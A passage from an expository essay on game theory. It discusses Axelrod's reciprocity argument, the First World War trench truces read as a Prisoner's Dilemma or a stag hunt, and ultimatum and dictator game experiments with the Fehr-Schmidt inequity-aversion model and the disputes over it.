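Axelrod's own argument for simplicity was that partners can understand a clear rule and adjust to it. The tournaments hardly tested this, since few of the programs tried to understand anything. Downing's did, and it learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. People try to read each other all the time, so clarity might be worth more to them than it was to the programs. (In a game played only once there is no earlier behaviour to read, so the case for simple rules there has to rest on something else.)

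Reciprocal strategies do better than unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection. Tit-for-tat, k42r, Gradual and the leading trained strategies differ in length, memory and how readily they retaliate, but they all decide whether to cooperate based on what the partner has done. Unconditional cooperators can be exploited, and unconditional defectors win matches but collect few points.

Binmore still rejects most of what makes the principle appealing. When Linster started his simulations with the 26 simplest possible programs instead of Axelrod's 63, more than half the population usually ended up playing the grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Much longer simulations by Daniel Probst, which allowed new strategies to appear, eventually favoured programs that are not nice. Binmore's example is tat-for-tit, his name for win-stay, lose-shift with a hostile opening. It defects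 until its partner also defects, and then cooperates until the partner defects again. Two such players lose a little in the first round and cooperate from then on, but tat-for-tit defects for ever against a player who always cooperates.

These strategies still reciprocate, in that they respond to how they are treated, so the robust part of Axelrod's advice is to reward cooperation and punish defection. Whether to open with cooperation, and how soon to forgive, depends on the length of the relationship, the rate of mistakes and how many people can be exploited. All of this also assumes that two players meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves. In larger groups, as Binmore points out, the person who punishes a cheat need not be the victim, so copying a partner's last move doesn't show who should punish.

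## The trench truces of the First World War as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Axelrod set the payoffs in his tournaments himself, so the programs were certainly playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The claim that people in a real situation are playing one has to be argued for. Axelrod's most famous attempt to do this, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), concerns the Western Front in the First World War, where enemy soldiers often avoided killing each other although their commanders wanted them to fight. He argued that these soldiers were in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and used a strategy much like tit-for-tat.

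His facts come from a 1980 history by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and some French and German material. Soldiers called the truces "live and let live". In some places neither side attacked at all, while in others the truce covered only mealtimes or certain spots that both sides treated as safe.

Truces began in various ways. In November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noticed that it was quiet when the rations came up after dark, presumably because the Germans were fetching theirs too. After a couple of nights his ration parties were laughing and talking on the way back. Elsewhere heavy rain stopped the fighting, which sometimes did not resume when the weather improved. Soldiers also made open agreements by shouting or signalling, but these became rare after headquarters court-martialled several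 men and punished whole battalions.

Unspoken arrangements lasted longer. One soldier remarked in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the ration wagons behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then stop British rations from getting through. A British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. This looked like aggression to headquarters. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land.

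### Axelrod's explanation

The players in Axelrod's model are battalions of about a thousand men. A battalion was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for attacks from its sector, and small enough to control its own soldiers. At any moment it could shoot to kill or to miss. Axelrod argued that shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the enemy did, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a major battle there, so T was greater than R and P greater than S. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint (R) to mutual killing (P), because in mutual killing each suffered for little relative gain.

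The generals had different payoffs from the soldiers in the trenches. The Allies expected to win by attrition, with Germany running out of men first, so their generals counted equal losses as a gain.

In mobile warfare, units rarely face the same enemy for long, and the theory predicts that they will fight. In the trenches, the same units faced each other for long periods, which gave each side the chance to retaliate and a reason to hold back. Much of what Ashworth found fits this. Soldiers retaliated when the other side broke a truce, and the exchange usually died down afterwards. If fear of retaliation kept the peace, a side that looked weak would invite attack, and soldiers did take care to show that they could retaliate. German snipers fired at the wall of a cottage until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners on both sides placed a few accurate shots where they would do no harm.

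Battalions changed places with those billeted behind them about every eight days, and each change could have ended the relationship between the opposing units. But the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements, so a truce could continue after the soldiers who started it had left.

Axelrod's most striking evidence is how the truces ended. The British high command began ordering raids on enemy trenches by parties of ten to two hundred men, partly to show the French that Britain was doing its share. A raid produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed, so a battalion could not fake one. After a raid neither side knew what to expect, and headquarters could order the next one regardless of what the soldiers wanted. According to Axelrod, the raids destroyed the truces, although the generals did not realise exactly what they were doing.

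The raids come closer to a test than the rest of the evidence, because one condition changed and behaviour changed with it. But they do little to show that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The collapse of the truces follows from any theory in which soldiers wanted a quiet life and could have one only while headquarters could not check on them.

Axelrod also concluded that cooperation changed the payoffs because the two sides began to care about each other, an effect his theory did not include. During one truce, a salvo of shells landed near some British soldiers, and a German climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame "that damned Prussian artillery". Raids had the opposite effect, because soldiers felt they owed their dead comrades revenge. If Axelrod is right, no single set of payoffs describes a truce from beginning to end.

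### How well the explanation fits Ashworth's history

The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, chose the trench study as a test because it is the best-known detailed application of the game to a real event, and arguably the best. They accept that many details of the truces fit the model, but argue that many others do not and that the model leaves out most of what needs explaining.

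Tit-for-tat answers one defection with one, but soldiers in the trenches commonly answered with two or three. If both sides had strictly followed a three-for-one rule, a single grenade would have brought 3 in reply, then 9, then 27. Axelrod suggested that the side that started the trouble would notice the heavy response and not escalate further, and that many shots missed anyway. That is plausible, but Northcott and Alexandrova point out that this damping was vital to the truces and that the tit-for-tat analysis does not account for it.

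Breaches are another problem, because two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never defect, whereas soldiers often broke truces, even before the raids. Axelrod could answer that real players make mistakes. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), he calls this the most important criticism of simple reciprocity and recommends adding some generosity. He also recalls having advised that a response should often be slightly smaller than the provocation. But allowing for mistakes makes the trench evidence harder to explain, because the soldiers' responses were larger than the provocation and many of their truces survived.

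The model's most serious gap is that it does not explain why most of the front had no truce. Ashworth estimated from regimental and other archives that truces existed about a quarter of the time. Axelrod applied his model to "the quiet sectors", so he had already selected the places where the soldiers cooperated. The theory of repeated games does not help identify those places. The folk theorem shows that constant fighting and lasting restraint can both be equilibria of the same game, so truces on a tenth of the front or on all of it would have fitted the theory equally well.

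Ashworth did explain the difference. Elite units had different attitudes and incentives from ordinary ones, and truces arose overwhelmingly where ordinary units faced each other. Interests also conflicted within each army. Gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry, so they had less to gain from a truce. Infantrymen gave them delicacies and told new artillery observers that they hoped the observers would not start trouble. When the enemy's guns did open fire, the infantry asked its own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press the gunners on their side to stop. This worked better than firing at the enemy's guns, which were hard to reach. Truces also broke down because of hotheads whom nobody could fully control, quarrels between front-line and other troops, and tunnelling under enemy trenches.

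A modeller could represent much of this by giving elite units, gunners and infantry different payoffs. Northcott and Alexandrova found that nobody had built such a successor to Axelrod's model. Anyone who did would need Ashworth's history to set the payoffs, and that history already explains the truces.

### What a soldier gained by firing

Northcott and Alexandrova also note that Axelrod's argument about the payoffs is informal and only one paragraph long. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had challenged it in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the same objection in *Methodology as ideology* (2008). He argues that the soldiers were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their risks. A soldier who fired gave away his position, and the enemy might shoot back. In a later post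 for Good Authority, Gelman adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to fire. He claims no special knowledge of the war and relies on the same history as Axelrod.

If Gelman is right, the puzzle becomes, as Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) puts it, "why the soldiers fought."

In the comments on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), a post on Gelman's blog, a reader objects that Axelrod's game is repeated and that the soldiers would have fired if they had met only once. The reply is that even in a single encounter, a soldier would have had no individual incentive to risk his life by shooting. The fact that the game is repeated cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the payoffs within a single round.

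Gelman and Axelrod disagree partly because they describe the choice differently. Gelman compares firing with not firing, while Axelrod compares shooting to kill with shooting to miss. A soldier who misses on purpose gives away his position just as much as one who shoots to kill. They also have different players in mind. The benefit that Axelrod describes, a weaker enemy in some future battle, goes to the whole battalion, while the danger of firing falls mainly on the man who fires. So a battalion might gain from shooting even if no soldier in it wanted to be the one to shoot. Finally, whether firing is worthwhile in a single round depends on how long the round lasts. If the enemy returns fire within seconds, that danger belongs in the current round's payoffs, and firing may not be worthwhile. If the enemy responds the next day, the response belongs to the repeated game, as Axelrod assumed.

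An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the danger of firing. Suppose a unit gets 6 points when both sides hold fire. Firing adds 1 point because it weakens the enemy for later, and subtracts *c* points because it exposes the unit. Enemy fire subtracts 4 points, but firing back restores 2 of these by making the enemy keep their heads down.

| What happens | Unit's payoff | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
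|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold fire | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only this unit fires | 7 − c | 6.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the enemy fires | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both fire | 5 − c | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |

When c is below 1, firing is dominant and the game is Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is above 3, holding fire is dominant, and Gelman's explanation of the truces is enough. When c is between 1 and 3, the best choice is to do whatever the enemy does, so the game is a stag hunt, as in Rousseau's story of the deer and the hare.

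A stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players choose with certainty: both hold fire, or both shoot. Which one a unit prefers depends on how far it trusts the enemy. If *q* is the probability that the enemy will hold fire, the unit expects 2 + 4q from holding fire and 5 − c + 2q from shooting. Holding fire is at least as good when

q ≥ (3 − c)/2

At c = 2, a unit should hold fire if it thinks the enemy is at least 50% likely to do the same. At c = 1.2, it needs to be at least 90% sure. Neither side can gain by attacking an enemy who is holding fire, so each needs reassurance that the other will hold fire, and neither has to make threats.

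Some of the evidence fits a stag hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Predictable shelling and apologies signalled to the enemy that no attack was coming. Ashworth wrote that raiding replaced a background expectation of trust with one of mistrust, which is enough to end a truce in a stag hunt. But snipers who cut holes in walls were making a threat, and the soldiers Ashworth studied knew that a credible threat deterred breaches. These threats suggest that someone was tempted to attack, and they count against the extreme case in which holding fire is the dominant strategy, since there would then be nothing to deter.

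A long Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to tell from a stag hunt. With the usual payoffs and a continuation weight of 0.9, a player who meets tit-for-tat earns 30 by playing tit-for-tat too and 14 by always defecting. Against constant defection, tit-for-tat earns 9 and defecting earns 10, so matching the other player's strategy is best in both cases, as it is in a stag hunt. A clearer test would be whether a unit opened fire just before it left a sector for good. It had a reason to do so in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would be gone before the enemy could reply, but not in a stag hunt.

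Probably no single game fits the whole front. A rifleman who had to show his head to fire took a large risk, while a gunner far behind the line took a small one and suffered less from return fire. The gunner might therefore have been willing to shoot whatever the other side did, which would explain why the infantry gave him presents.

### Other uses for the model

Axelrod has since described the purpose of such models more modestly. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000), he writes that most game theory is meant more to illuminate basic principles than to represent any particular case accurately. In his memoir, he writes that he meant the trenches as an illustration and did not expect them to convince anyone, since he had picked one historical event out of a huge number. Many readers found the example compelling anyway. His replies to critics there cover mistakes, the folk theorem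 and rival strategies, but not the payoffs in the trenches.

This defence is reasonable for the tournaments, but it does not match Axelrod's "main goal" in 1984, which was to explain how the truces started, what sustained them, why they broke down and why few other wars had them. If he meant only to isolate reciprocity, he chose a force that was at work, but the soldiers already understood it. Ashworth retells a soldier's story in which British headquarters demands a raid to obtain prisoners or a corpse. British troops visit the Germans and offer money and a stray German dog in exchange for a volunteer. The Germans refuse but hand over the body of a man who has just died, on condition that he gets a decent burial, so the raid officially takes place and everybody is satisfied.

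Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the model taught nobody anything about the truces and even drew attention away from what mattered, such as how the truces started and why most sectors had none. That is a little harsh, because Axelrod's answer to his last question, that trench warfare kept the same small units facing each other for long periods, is a general claim about wars that researchers could check against other static fronts. Confirming it would not show that the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since time also helps players in a stag hunt build trust.

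The model may also be useful because it describes many different situations in the same way, from arms races to price wars. Northcott and Alexandrova respond by citing the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues that a unifying theory must rule some things out as well as cover a wide range. They doubt that theories based on maximising utility meet this standard, because almost any behaviour can count as maximising something. In their view, treating payoffs as only a record of choices does not save the explanation, because it would leave out the fear and trust that Ashworth's account depends on, and the model would still make false predictions about what people do.

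Northcott and Alexandrova counted almost 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1960 in JSTOR, a database of academic journals, but found few that applied the game carefully to a real event. They credit it with inspiring better explanations of how entrepreneurs and venture capitalists deal with each other, and they think other models of rational choice have helped in the design of spectrum auctions. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, similarly finds practically no successful empirical applications from three decades of computer simulations of the repeated game.

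Axelrod's memoir also cites a study by Paul Huth of 58 attempts to deter an immediate military threat between 1885 and 1983. A defender that matched the attacker's military preparations had a 33% better chance of success than one that did less or more. This is evidence that reciprocity is good policy in a crisis. But it comes from comparing defenders' responses, and it would be just as useful if the countries' payoffs did not form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

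Advice drawn from the model depends on having the right game. A battalion that wants a truce should make sure the enemy fears retaliation if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but feels safe if it is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a display of marksmanship could do harm if the enemy mistook it for the start of an attack.

### Looking for the game among animals

Animals might seem a better place to look for a Prisoner's Dilemma, because biologists can define payoffs as fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, without guessing at motives. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the repeated game to evolution. They argued that even bacteria could play it, since a strategy requires only a response to what others do, not foresight.

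Axelrod's favourite example is an experiment by Manfred Milinski on sticklebacks, small fish that swim up to a predator to inspect it. Two fish together are safer than one, but a fish that hangs back can watch while its companion takes the risk. Milinski put a single stickleback in front of a model pike and used a mirror to give it an apparent companion. The fish usually went closer to the pike when its reflection kept level than when the reflection lagged behind. Axelrod takes this as a strong hint of reciprocity, but the fish could also simply have been cautious, since approaching is less dangerous with a companion alongside.

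The doubts about such cases mostly concern payoffs. Northcott and Alexandrova quote the biologists Clements and Stephens, who wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence, in nature or in the laboratory, that unrelated animals cooperate when the payoffs are known to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2002 Johnson and colleagues called examples in nature virtually non-existent. They questioned the examples of the inspecting fish, animals that remove each other's parasites, and lions that defend a territory together. They accepted only one case, a virus that Paul Turner and Lin Chao had studied in 1999.

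By 2023 Axelrod could cite growing evidence of reciprocity among birds, vampire bats and monkeys. Reciprocity is easier to establish than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a biologist can watch one animal return another's favour. To establish a Prisoner's Dilemma, the biologist also has to know how each animal would have fared if it had refused to cooperate, and the same outcome is often worth more to one animal than to the other.

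## The ultimatum game and what players try to maximise

An experimenter who pays people in cash knows at least what they stand to earn, whereas an observer couldn't tell how much the soldiers or the fish valued each outcome. If people then give up money in a game too simple to misunderstand, they probably care about something besides money.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, but if she rejects, neither gets anything. The players usually do not know who their partner is and play only once, so nobody can build a reputation or take revenge later.

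Suppose both players care only about their own money. The responder must choose between the offer and nothing, so she accepts any amount above zero. The proposer can work this out, so he offers the smallest coin available and keeps the rest.

This result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat that they would not carry out. This condition rules out many other Nash equilibria. If the responder's strategy is to reject anything below 40%, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40%, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. The same argument works for any other percentage. But a proposer who is sure that the responder cares only about money has no reason to believe the threat.

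### What people offer and what they refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first of these experiments in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. When the players came back a week later, only two proposers offered half and the average fell to 32%. Experience had moved the proposers slightly towards the theoretical prediction, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

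Later experiments gave similar results. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from several countries. About 71% of them were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Almost nobody offered more than half, and responders often rejected low offers.

A selfish proposer who expects a low offer to be turned down will also offer a good share, so the offers alone do not show that proposers are generous. The rejections are better evidence of what players try to maximise. People misjudge many games because they reason only a step or two ahead, but that does not explain why a responder turns down two dollars, since the responder does not have to predict what anyone will do.

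Small stakes do not seem to fully explain why people make near-equal offers and reject low ones. Lisa Cameron tested this in Indonesia with 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for her subjects. In Fehr and Schmidt's summary, 57% of her proposers offered between 40% and 50%, compared with 66% when the sum was a fifth as large. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) describes a study by Munier and Zaharia in France and Romania that raised the stakes from about $7 to fifty times as much. The smallest share that responders would accept fell from about 34% to 29% in France, and from about 18% to 13% in Romania. At the higher stakes, the French responders were still prepared to turn down nearly $100.

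Large enough sums do change behaviour. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in poor villages in India for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), with stakes of up to about 1,600 hours' wages and instructions that encouraged proposers to make low offers. Rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. Responders who reject an offer are evidently paying for something, but there is a limit to how much they will pay.

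### Offers in small-scale societies

Most of the early subjects were students in rich countries, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders accepted nearly all the low offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

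Two features of a society predicted much of the variation. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. A whaling crew, for instance, has to work together and then divide a large catch by agreed rules. Individual differences such as age, sex and wealth explained very little.

With only 15 societies, these correlations cannot show that markets make people fair. But they do rule out the simple view that the game reveals a sense of fairness that is the same everywhere. Eckel and Gintis also report large differences among 11 villages in rural Mexico, where the average minimum that responders would accept ranged from 25% to 50%.

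Binmore and a fellow economist, Avner Shaked, suspect that players in the small-scale societies were simply inexperienced. Eckel and Gintis reply that everyone had to show they understood the game before taking part, and that a second large round of fieldwork gave similar results. Their reply addresses misunderstanding better than inexperience, because people can understand the rules of an unfamiliar game and still play it as they would a familiar one. Henrich and colleagues themselves thought that players were doing something like this.

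### An objective function with fairness in it

If people are not maximising their own money, the obvious repair is to write down what else they want. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the version that economists use most. For two players, it is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second applies only when the player has less than the other, and subtracts α for each dollar of the gap. The third applies only when she has more, and subtracts β for each dollar. Someone with α = β = 0 cares only about money. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with β = 1 would burn a dollar just to reduce her lead.

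Suppose that the sum is 1 and the responder's offer is a share s of less than one half. The proposer would keep 1 − s, so she would be behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and there is no gap. She accepts if

s ≥ α(1 − 2s), which gives s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below 20%, and one with α = 1 rejects offers below a third. Even one with α = 4 accepts four ninths, and no value of α leads a responder to reject an equal split. Responders also accept anything above one half, because they would lose more by rejecting it than they suffer from being ahead.

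If the responder accepts s, the proposer's utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

The proposer's utility rises with his offer s when β is above 1/2, so he offers half even if the responder would take less. When β is below 1/2, he wants to keep as much as he can and shares only to avoid rejection.

How much that risk restrains him depends on the responders. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4. These four types accept anything, at least a quarter, at least a third, and at least four ninths. A proposer who knows these percentages but not his partner's type can calculate his expected utility from each offer:

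| Offer | Responders who accept | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 90% | **0.600** | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.556 | **0.528** | 0.489 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

In this population, even a proposer with no sense of fairness should offer a third. If he follows the textbook prediction and offers almost nothing, he earns half as much. So a player who knows exactly what he is trying to maximise can still earn much less if he is wrong about what the other player is trying to maximise.

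The function's threshold, α/(1 + 2α), is a share of the money and does not depend on how much money there is, so a responder who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of a year's wages. The results from India, and the smaller changes in France and Romania, contradict this.

### What the function predicts in other games

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why the same kinds of people who insist on fairness in the ultimatum game seem to disregard it in markets. This is harder than explaining rejections alone, which only requires adding a term to the utility function that makes them rational.

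Alvin Roth and colleagues ran both games in four countries. In their market game, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest. Within five or six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. The money-only model predicts this, but Fehr and Schmidt prove that their function does too, whatever the values of α and β. A proposer who loses the bidding gets nothing and ends up behind the responder. If he bids slightly more than the others, he still ends up behind, but with a little money. No single proposer can bring about an equal outcome, however much he cares about equality.

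Competition among responders works in a similar way. Güth and two other colleagues had one proposer make an offer to five responders, then randomly chose one of those who accepted to receive it. By the fifth and last round, 71% of the responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. A responder who hates unfair offers gains nothing by rejecting one if someone else will accept it.

Fairness affects the outcome when a single person can spoil an unfair deal, which explains both results. Fehr and Schmidt infer that fairness should matter more in labour markets than in most goods markets. A worker who has accepted a low wage can still work less hard, whereas a shopper has no similar way to retaliate against a seller. In experiments, employers offer wages well above the minimum even when workers compete for the job, and better-paid workers put in more effort.

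The function also changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a different way from the concern for others in the earlier worked example. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as money. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but is ahead by 5, so the outcome is worth 5 − 5β to her. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so she prefers to cooperate if β is at least 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so she defects. With such a β, her best choice is to do what the other player does, and if both players are like this, the game is a stag hunt. A player who simply valued the other's points could instead be playing chicken, so knowing that people have "social preferences" is not enough to tell which game they are in.

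This gives Fehr and Schmidt a testable prediction. If one player moves first and the other sees the move, even a selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate, provided he expects the second to return the favour. In experiments, first movers cooperate much more often than players who choose simultaneously, and second movers frequently reciprocate.

In a public goods game, each player can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally, but each dollar returns less than a dollar to the person who put it in. In the final round, about 73% of players contribute nothing. When players could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt argue that without punishment, one selfish player can be enough to ruin cooperation, because the others do not want to fall behind. They argue that punishment can preserve cooperation if even one player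 dislikes being behind strongly enough to pay to punish others.

### The dispute over the parameters

For some of these results, Fehr and Schmidt had to assume how α and β were distributed across people. They said they chose a distribution that fitted the ultimatum game and then checked whether it also fitted the other games. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, argues that the other games had influenced their choice.

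Shaked's best example is β. An offer of half shows only that the proposer's β is at least 0.5. About 40% of proposers offered half, and Fehr and Schmidt gave them all β = 0.6, although 0.55 or 0.9 would fit the ultimatum data equally well. Shaked points out that their explanation of the public goods game with punishment requires these people to have a β of at least 0.6, while their explanation of the market with competing responders requires enough people to have a β below about 0.83.

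Explaining the punishment game also requires people with both a high α and a high β. The ultimatum data show how common each is, but not whether the same people have both, because nobody recorded the same person's choices as both proposer and responder. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the two were perfectly correlated. Even with that assumption, their distribution implied that almost everyone would contribute nothing to a public good without punishment, but about a quarter of players did contribute.

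In their paper *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the dispute as a case study of what they saw as lax standards in the field. They added that Fehr and Schmidt had used a different distribution in three later papers on contracts, in which 60% of people were purely selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply that they never said the ultimatum data singled out one distribution, and that they called their own test "rather crude" at the time. They later simplified the distribution because games with four types of player were too tedious to solve, and they used the same simpler one in all three papers. They also note that Binmore and Shaked now accept that the inequity aversion model does no worse than the money-only model in the two market games and in the public goods game without punishment.

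Shaked is right about the calibration. If researchers choose a number while looking at the data it is supposed to explain, agreement with that data is weak evidence, even if they admit that the test is crude. But the result for competing proposers needs no calibration, since it holds for all values of α and β. One result in the contract experiments does not need it either. An employer could either pay a generous wage in advance and hope for effort, or promise a voluntary bonus afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt derive that bonus contracts should do better whatever the mix of fair and selfish people, and bonus contracts did do better in the experiments.

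The numerical predictions in that experiment were less reliable. Average effort was 5.2, close to the 5.4 the model implied, but the average bonus was 10.4 instead of 6.2. Many employers also fitted neither type. They paid bonuses too small to equalise earnings, and some paid a bonus one time but not another for the same effort.

Binmore and Shaked prefer an explanation based on social norms. In their account, people arrive with habits from everyday life, and the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. If the resulting behaviour is near a Nash equilibrium, it persists. Otherwise it drifts towards one. Any division is a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, so a norm of near-equal offers can last. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they point out that about 90% of players defect after ten or so trials.

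Fehr and Schmidt object that nobody has listed the norms or said which presentation of a game triggers which norm, so the norm account can accommodate any division in the ultimatum game or the market game. The criticism is fair, and Shaked makes the same one about α and β. Still, one advantage of the norm account is that it fits the differences between the Machiguenga and the Lamalera rather naturally.

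In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) offer a more precise alternative, in which players care only about money but learn by trial and error. A responder who mistakenly rejects a small offer loses very little, so she is slow to correct the mistake. The proposer loses a lot when his offer is rejected, so he quickly learns to offer more. Play can then settle at a generous division before responders have learned to accept less. This could explain why experience does not remove high offers. But Eckel and Gintis describe experiments in which responders rejected low offers less often when they knew a computer had generated them. Slow learning about money does not explain this difference.

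### Estimating the parameters instead of choosing them

Since 1999, researchers have estimated α and β in many experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 and the average β was 0.331, both clearly above zero. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that selective publication had produced this result. A responder with the average α would reject any offer below about 24% of the total.

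Fehr and Schmidt's original model assumed that being behind (α) always matters to people at least as much as being ahead (β), but α was larger than β in only about 40% of the studies that estimated both. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, which would mean that people don't mind being behind or even like the other person to do well.

The estimates also depend on the kind of task. In another version of the meta-analysis, reported in *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), the average α was 0.266 when one person divided money and the other had no say, and 0.727 in games where both made choices. These values imply minimum acceptable offers of 17% and 30% respectively. If α were a fixed trait of a person, it should not nearly triple when the other player also gets to make a choice.

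Fehr and Schmidt themselves proposed a better test of their model than their calibration. The same people would play several games, and experimenters would estimate each person's parameters from one game and use them to predict what that person does in the next. Experimenters have since run this test with the ultimatum game, a division task, a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The model predicted group behaviour reasonably well but individual behaviour much less well.

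Because of this pattern, an employer may be able to use the function to predict how a large workforce will react to a pay cut, but a negotiator facing one particular person has to learn about that person in some other way.

### Motives that the function leaves out

The experiments with computer-made offers show that the Fehr-Schmidt function leaves out the proposer's intentions. An offer of 20% leaves the responder with the same money whether a person or a computer chose it, so the function gives her the same utility in both cases. People who reject it only when it comes from a person must be reacting to what the proposer meant by it. Guala raised this difficulty about reciprocity.

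Several rival models try to include such motives. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones, but the model is much harder to apply and covers only two-player games. In Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, people become angry at anyone who falls short of a minimum level of altruism. Gary Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the total amount of money and about whoever has least, and they have evidence against the idea that people simply dislike inequality. When people could either split the money 400 each or keep 400 and give the other person 750, 69% chose the unequal division. Half were willing to give up 25 so that the other person could have 350 more.

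Those subjects were students, and the choice of subjects affects the results. Fehr and Charness compare studies that used the same test to sort people into types. In student samples, between 7% and 12% disliked inequality in both directions and between 29% and 58% were selfish. In broad population samples, between 23% and 68% disliked inequality and only 5% to 20% were selfish. On this evidence, the usual reliance on students makes people look more selfish than they are, although critics sometimes suspect that laboratory experiments exaggerate how much people care about others.

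People also disagree about whether fair means equal. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues let people invest money at a randomly assigned high or low rate of return, then divide a pair's combined earnings. They estimated that 43.5% thought an equal division was fair regardless of what each person had contributed, 38.1% wanted to divide in proportion to what each had invested, and 18.4% thought people should keep what their investment had produced, including any gains from luck. In a later sample the figures were 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%. A person who keeps most of the money may therefore be acting on a different view of fairness from the experimenter's.

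### Excuses and the option to take

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split, so fear of rejection cannot explain generosity. People still give away about 20% on average, compared with typical ultimatum offers of around 40%, which suggests that both fairness and fear of rejection motivate ultimatum offers.

The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts dictators' choices poorly. It implies that a dictator with β above 1/2 gives half and one with β below 1/2 gives nothing. In one well-known experiment, about 20% gave nothing and 20% gave half, but the other 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that this refutes the simple version. They suggest that the discomfort of being ahead may grow faster as the gap widens, which would fit the data but allow more freedom in choosing the function.

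A deeper problem is that giving depends on features of the game that do not change the possible payoffs. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang first let dictators choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal division. In another version, dictators still saw that they would get $6 or $5 but did not know which choice was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click, and among all the dictators whose options were in fact the same as in the first version, most took the $6.

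A person who wanted the other to have a fair share would have clicked. Many of these people seem to have wanted to avoid *knowingly* treating someone unfairly, a different goal that leads to different behaviour when they have an excuse. Linh Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis of such experiments, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), found that about 40% of people chose not to know, and that generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points when people could avoid knowing.

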